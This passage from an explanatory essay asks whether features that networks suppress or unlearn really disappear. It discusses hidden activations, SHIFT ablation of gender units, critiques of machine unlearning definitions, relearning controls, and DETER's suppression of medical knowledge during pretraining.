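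A feature can also remain detectable when its outputs are low. In a version of the network with a smooth response instead of a sharp threshold, suppression reduced B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUC barely changed (0.853 before, 0.851 after). Someone with the exact outputs could still detect B about as well as before, though rounding them would hide it. So even on the output view, anyone who claims that a feature has stopped mattering has to state how small an effect must be to count as none.

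B survived in the hidden activations of these networks because their first half was frozen during training. When Samanta and colleagues trained that half too, the strength of B's hidden contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the old offset then failed to recover B (AUC 0.501), and a linear probe was close to chance. Some information about B remained, since a more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, although its performance fell to chance when they added a little noise.

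They also found that B had faded because it carried no information about the other features and disturbed their outputs, so shrinking it reduced the error. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's contribution just as much, provided B still appeared in the inputs. A watermark that accompanies the right answer, by contrast, helps with the remaining task, so further training on biased data can strengthen it, as happened with gender in Deng and colleagues' networks.

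Restoring B this way requires the old offset from a saved copy of the network, and nobody knows whether features in large models are hidden in the same way. But the study shows that a network whose output gives no sign of a feature can be in any of several internal states.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Researchers can also remove a feature from the body and check whether a new last layer learns it again. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. They trained last layers on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did.

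SHIFT has four steps:

1. Use attribution to find the sparse autoencoder units that contribute most to the classifier's answers. There were 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Have a person look at text that activates each unit and judge whether the unit is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia units and 43 of the Gemma units irrelevant, many of them because they tracked gender.
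3. Ablate the irrelevant units.
4. Optionally, fit a new last layer to the same biased data while the units stay ablated.

The classifiers' test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often a classifier's answer matched the one that gender alone would suggest, so 50% means its answers were unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
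|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random units ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT, steps 1–3 | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with new last layer | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The original classifiers' predictions depended more on gender than on profession. After SHIFT, gender had almost no influence, and that influence did not return when the new layer learned from perfectly biased data. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a new layer fitted to biased data lost nearly all of GroupDRO's advantage. The tasks and networks differ, but a likely reason for the different results is that SHIFT kept the gender units switched off while the new layer was learning. The layer had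 to rely on the remaining information, which was mostly about profession.

SHIFT does not erase gender, because the language model's weights still compute the ablated units and removing the ablation would restore them. If the ablation counts as part of the network, the last layer has lost most of its access to gender, but if only the weights count, the model can represent gender as well as before. Marks and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so it is also unclear whether training the whole model would let information about gender reach that layer through other units.

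### Relearning and its control

Another test, suggested by the capacity view, is to train the network on the feature again and see how quickly the feature returns. This test is common in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge, or the effects of particular data, from models. If a model relearns something after a few examples, researchers often conclude that it was never fully removed.

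What counts as unlearning is itself in dispute. In June 2026, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argued that the term should cover only the removal of a specified set of training data. Let D be all the training data and F the part to be forgotten. The unlearned model Θ′ should then be nearly indistinguishable from a model Θ_R trained from scratch on D without F:

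Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

Here 𝓛 is the distribution of models that the procedure can produce, since training involves chance. Dist measures how far apart two distributions are, and τ is the largest distance allowed.

According to Yoon and colleagues, much of what researchers call unlearning instead makes certain answers less likely, scrambles activations, overwrites facts or trains the model to refuse. Popular benchmarks often count a failure to give the original answer as success. A model that refuses every question would then score better than one that never saw the data, because the model that never saw it might still give partly correct answers.

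Their definition covers deleting data, while a team that wants to remove a watermark's influence may be willing to keep the marked pictures. The comparison with Θ_R is still just as useful for features. A network that relearns a feature quickly may be learning it from scratch, so the test needs a control network that never had the feature. For a watermark, the control could be a network trained on the same pictures with the mark painted out.

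Suppose a retrained network relies on the mark again after 200 marked pictures. If the control needs 5,000, the retrained network probably kept something that helped it relearn. If the control also needs 200, then 200 pictures are enough to teach the mark from scratch, and the fast relearning isn't evidence that anything survived.

An experiment in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the test can be without this control. The researchers applied several unlearning methods to a language model that had never learned about certain invented authors, then trained it on facts about them. The model's ability to reproduce the facts rose substantially in every case, even where it had been very low before the training. Someone who saw only the low score and the later rise might have concluded that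 the methods had hidden knowledge that the model in fact never had.

The control must be chosen carefully if the network was pretrained on other data. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a body that had been pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on their bird pictures. This network's worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the body was also trained on those pictures. The researchers also found that gender became less decodable in many networks during training on CelebA. A network can therefore be able to detect a spurious feature before the training that makes it rely on that feature.

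A useful control for Deng and colleagues' experiment would be a pretrained body never exposed to the biased photographs. If a new layer on that body also scored about 40%, the GroupDRO result would be little evidence of how much of the shortcut remained.

### Suppression that slows down new learning

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) compared two ways of keeping a subject out of a language model from the start, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The first method removed the most medical 20% of the text before training. The second did the same, but after every 50 training steps it also took one step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

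They then trained each model on medical research articles until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how many tokens of medical text this took. The last column is for RMU, which Glarou and Jaggi applied to the filtered model. RMU suppresses a subject after pretraining by pushing the model's activations on that subject towards a random direction.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | Ratio to filtering alone | Ratio for RMU |
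|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 1.5 |

In the largest model, medicine took about 20 times as much training to learn with suppression during pretraining as with filtering alone. This suppression barely changed how well the model predicted other text. Suppression after pretraining increased the training needed by much less.

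This is a problem for the simple form of the capacity view. The filtered model is the closest in the experiment to one that never learned medicine, although the filter probably missed some medical text. Yet it caught up after only about 100,000 tokens. If being able to restore a capacity with little training counts as continued use, this model would count as still using knowledge it had mostly never had.

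The slower model does not prove the opposite either. Neither model had been allowed to learn medicine properly, so taking 20 times as long to learn it cannot mean that the slower one had forgotten 20 times as much. The experiment measures resistance to learning, and a network can resist learning a feature that it still encodes. In the suppressed toy network, u1 tracks the mark perfectly, but ordinary training cannot restore its effect because small changes to the weights do nothing. Li and colleagues use a similar principle as a defence, pushing the inputs of selected units so far below their thresholds that little of the training signal gets through.

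The capacity view is easier to defend as a comparison between networks. A network has kept something of a feature if it relearns the feature faster than a network that never had it. Equal or slower relearning is less conclusive, because the feature may be gone or something may be blocking the training. Probing the activations or restoring old offsets can help to distinguish these cases.

Even in this form, the capacity view differs from the output view, which concerns whether a feature affects the network's present answers. A network that relearns a watermark unusually fast has kept something, but the watermark may not affect any of its present answers. Similarly, gender might have no effect on the GroupDRO network's answers now but could affect them after someone replaces its last layer.
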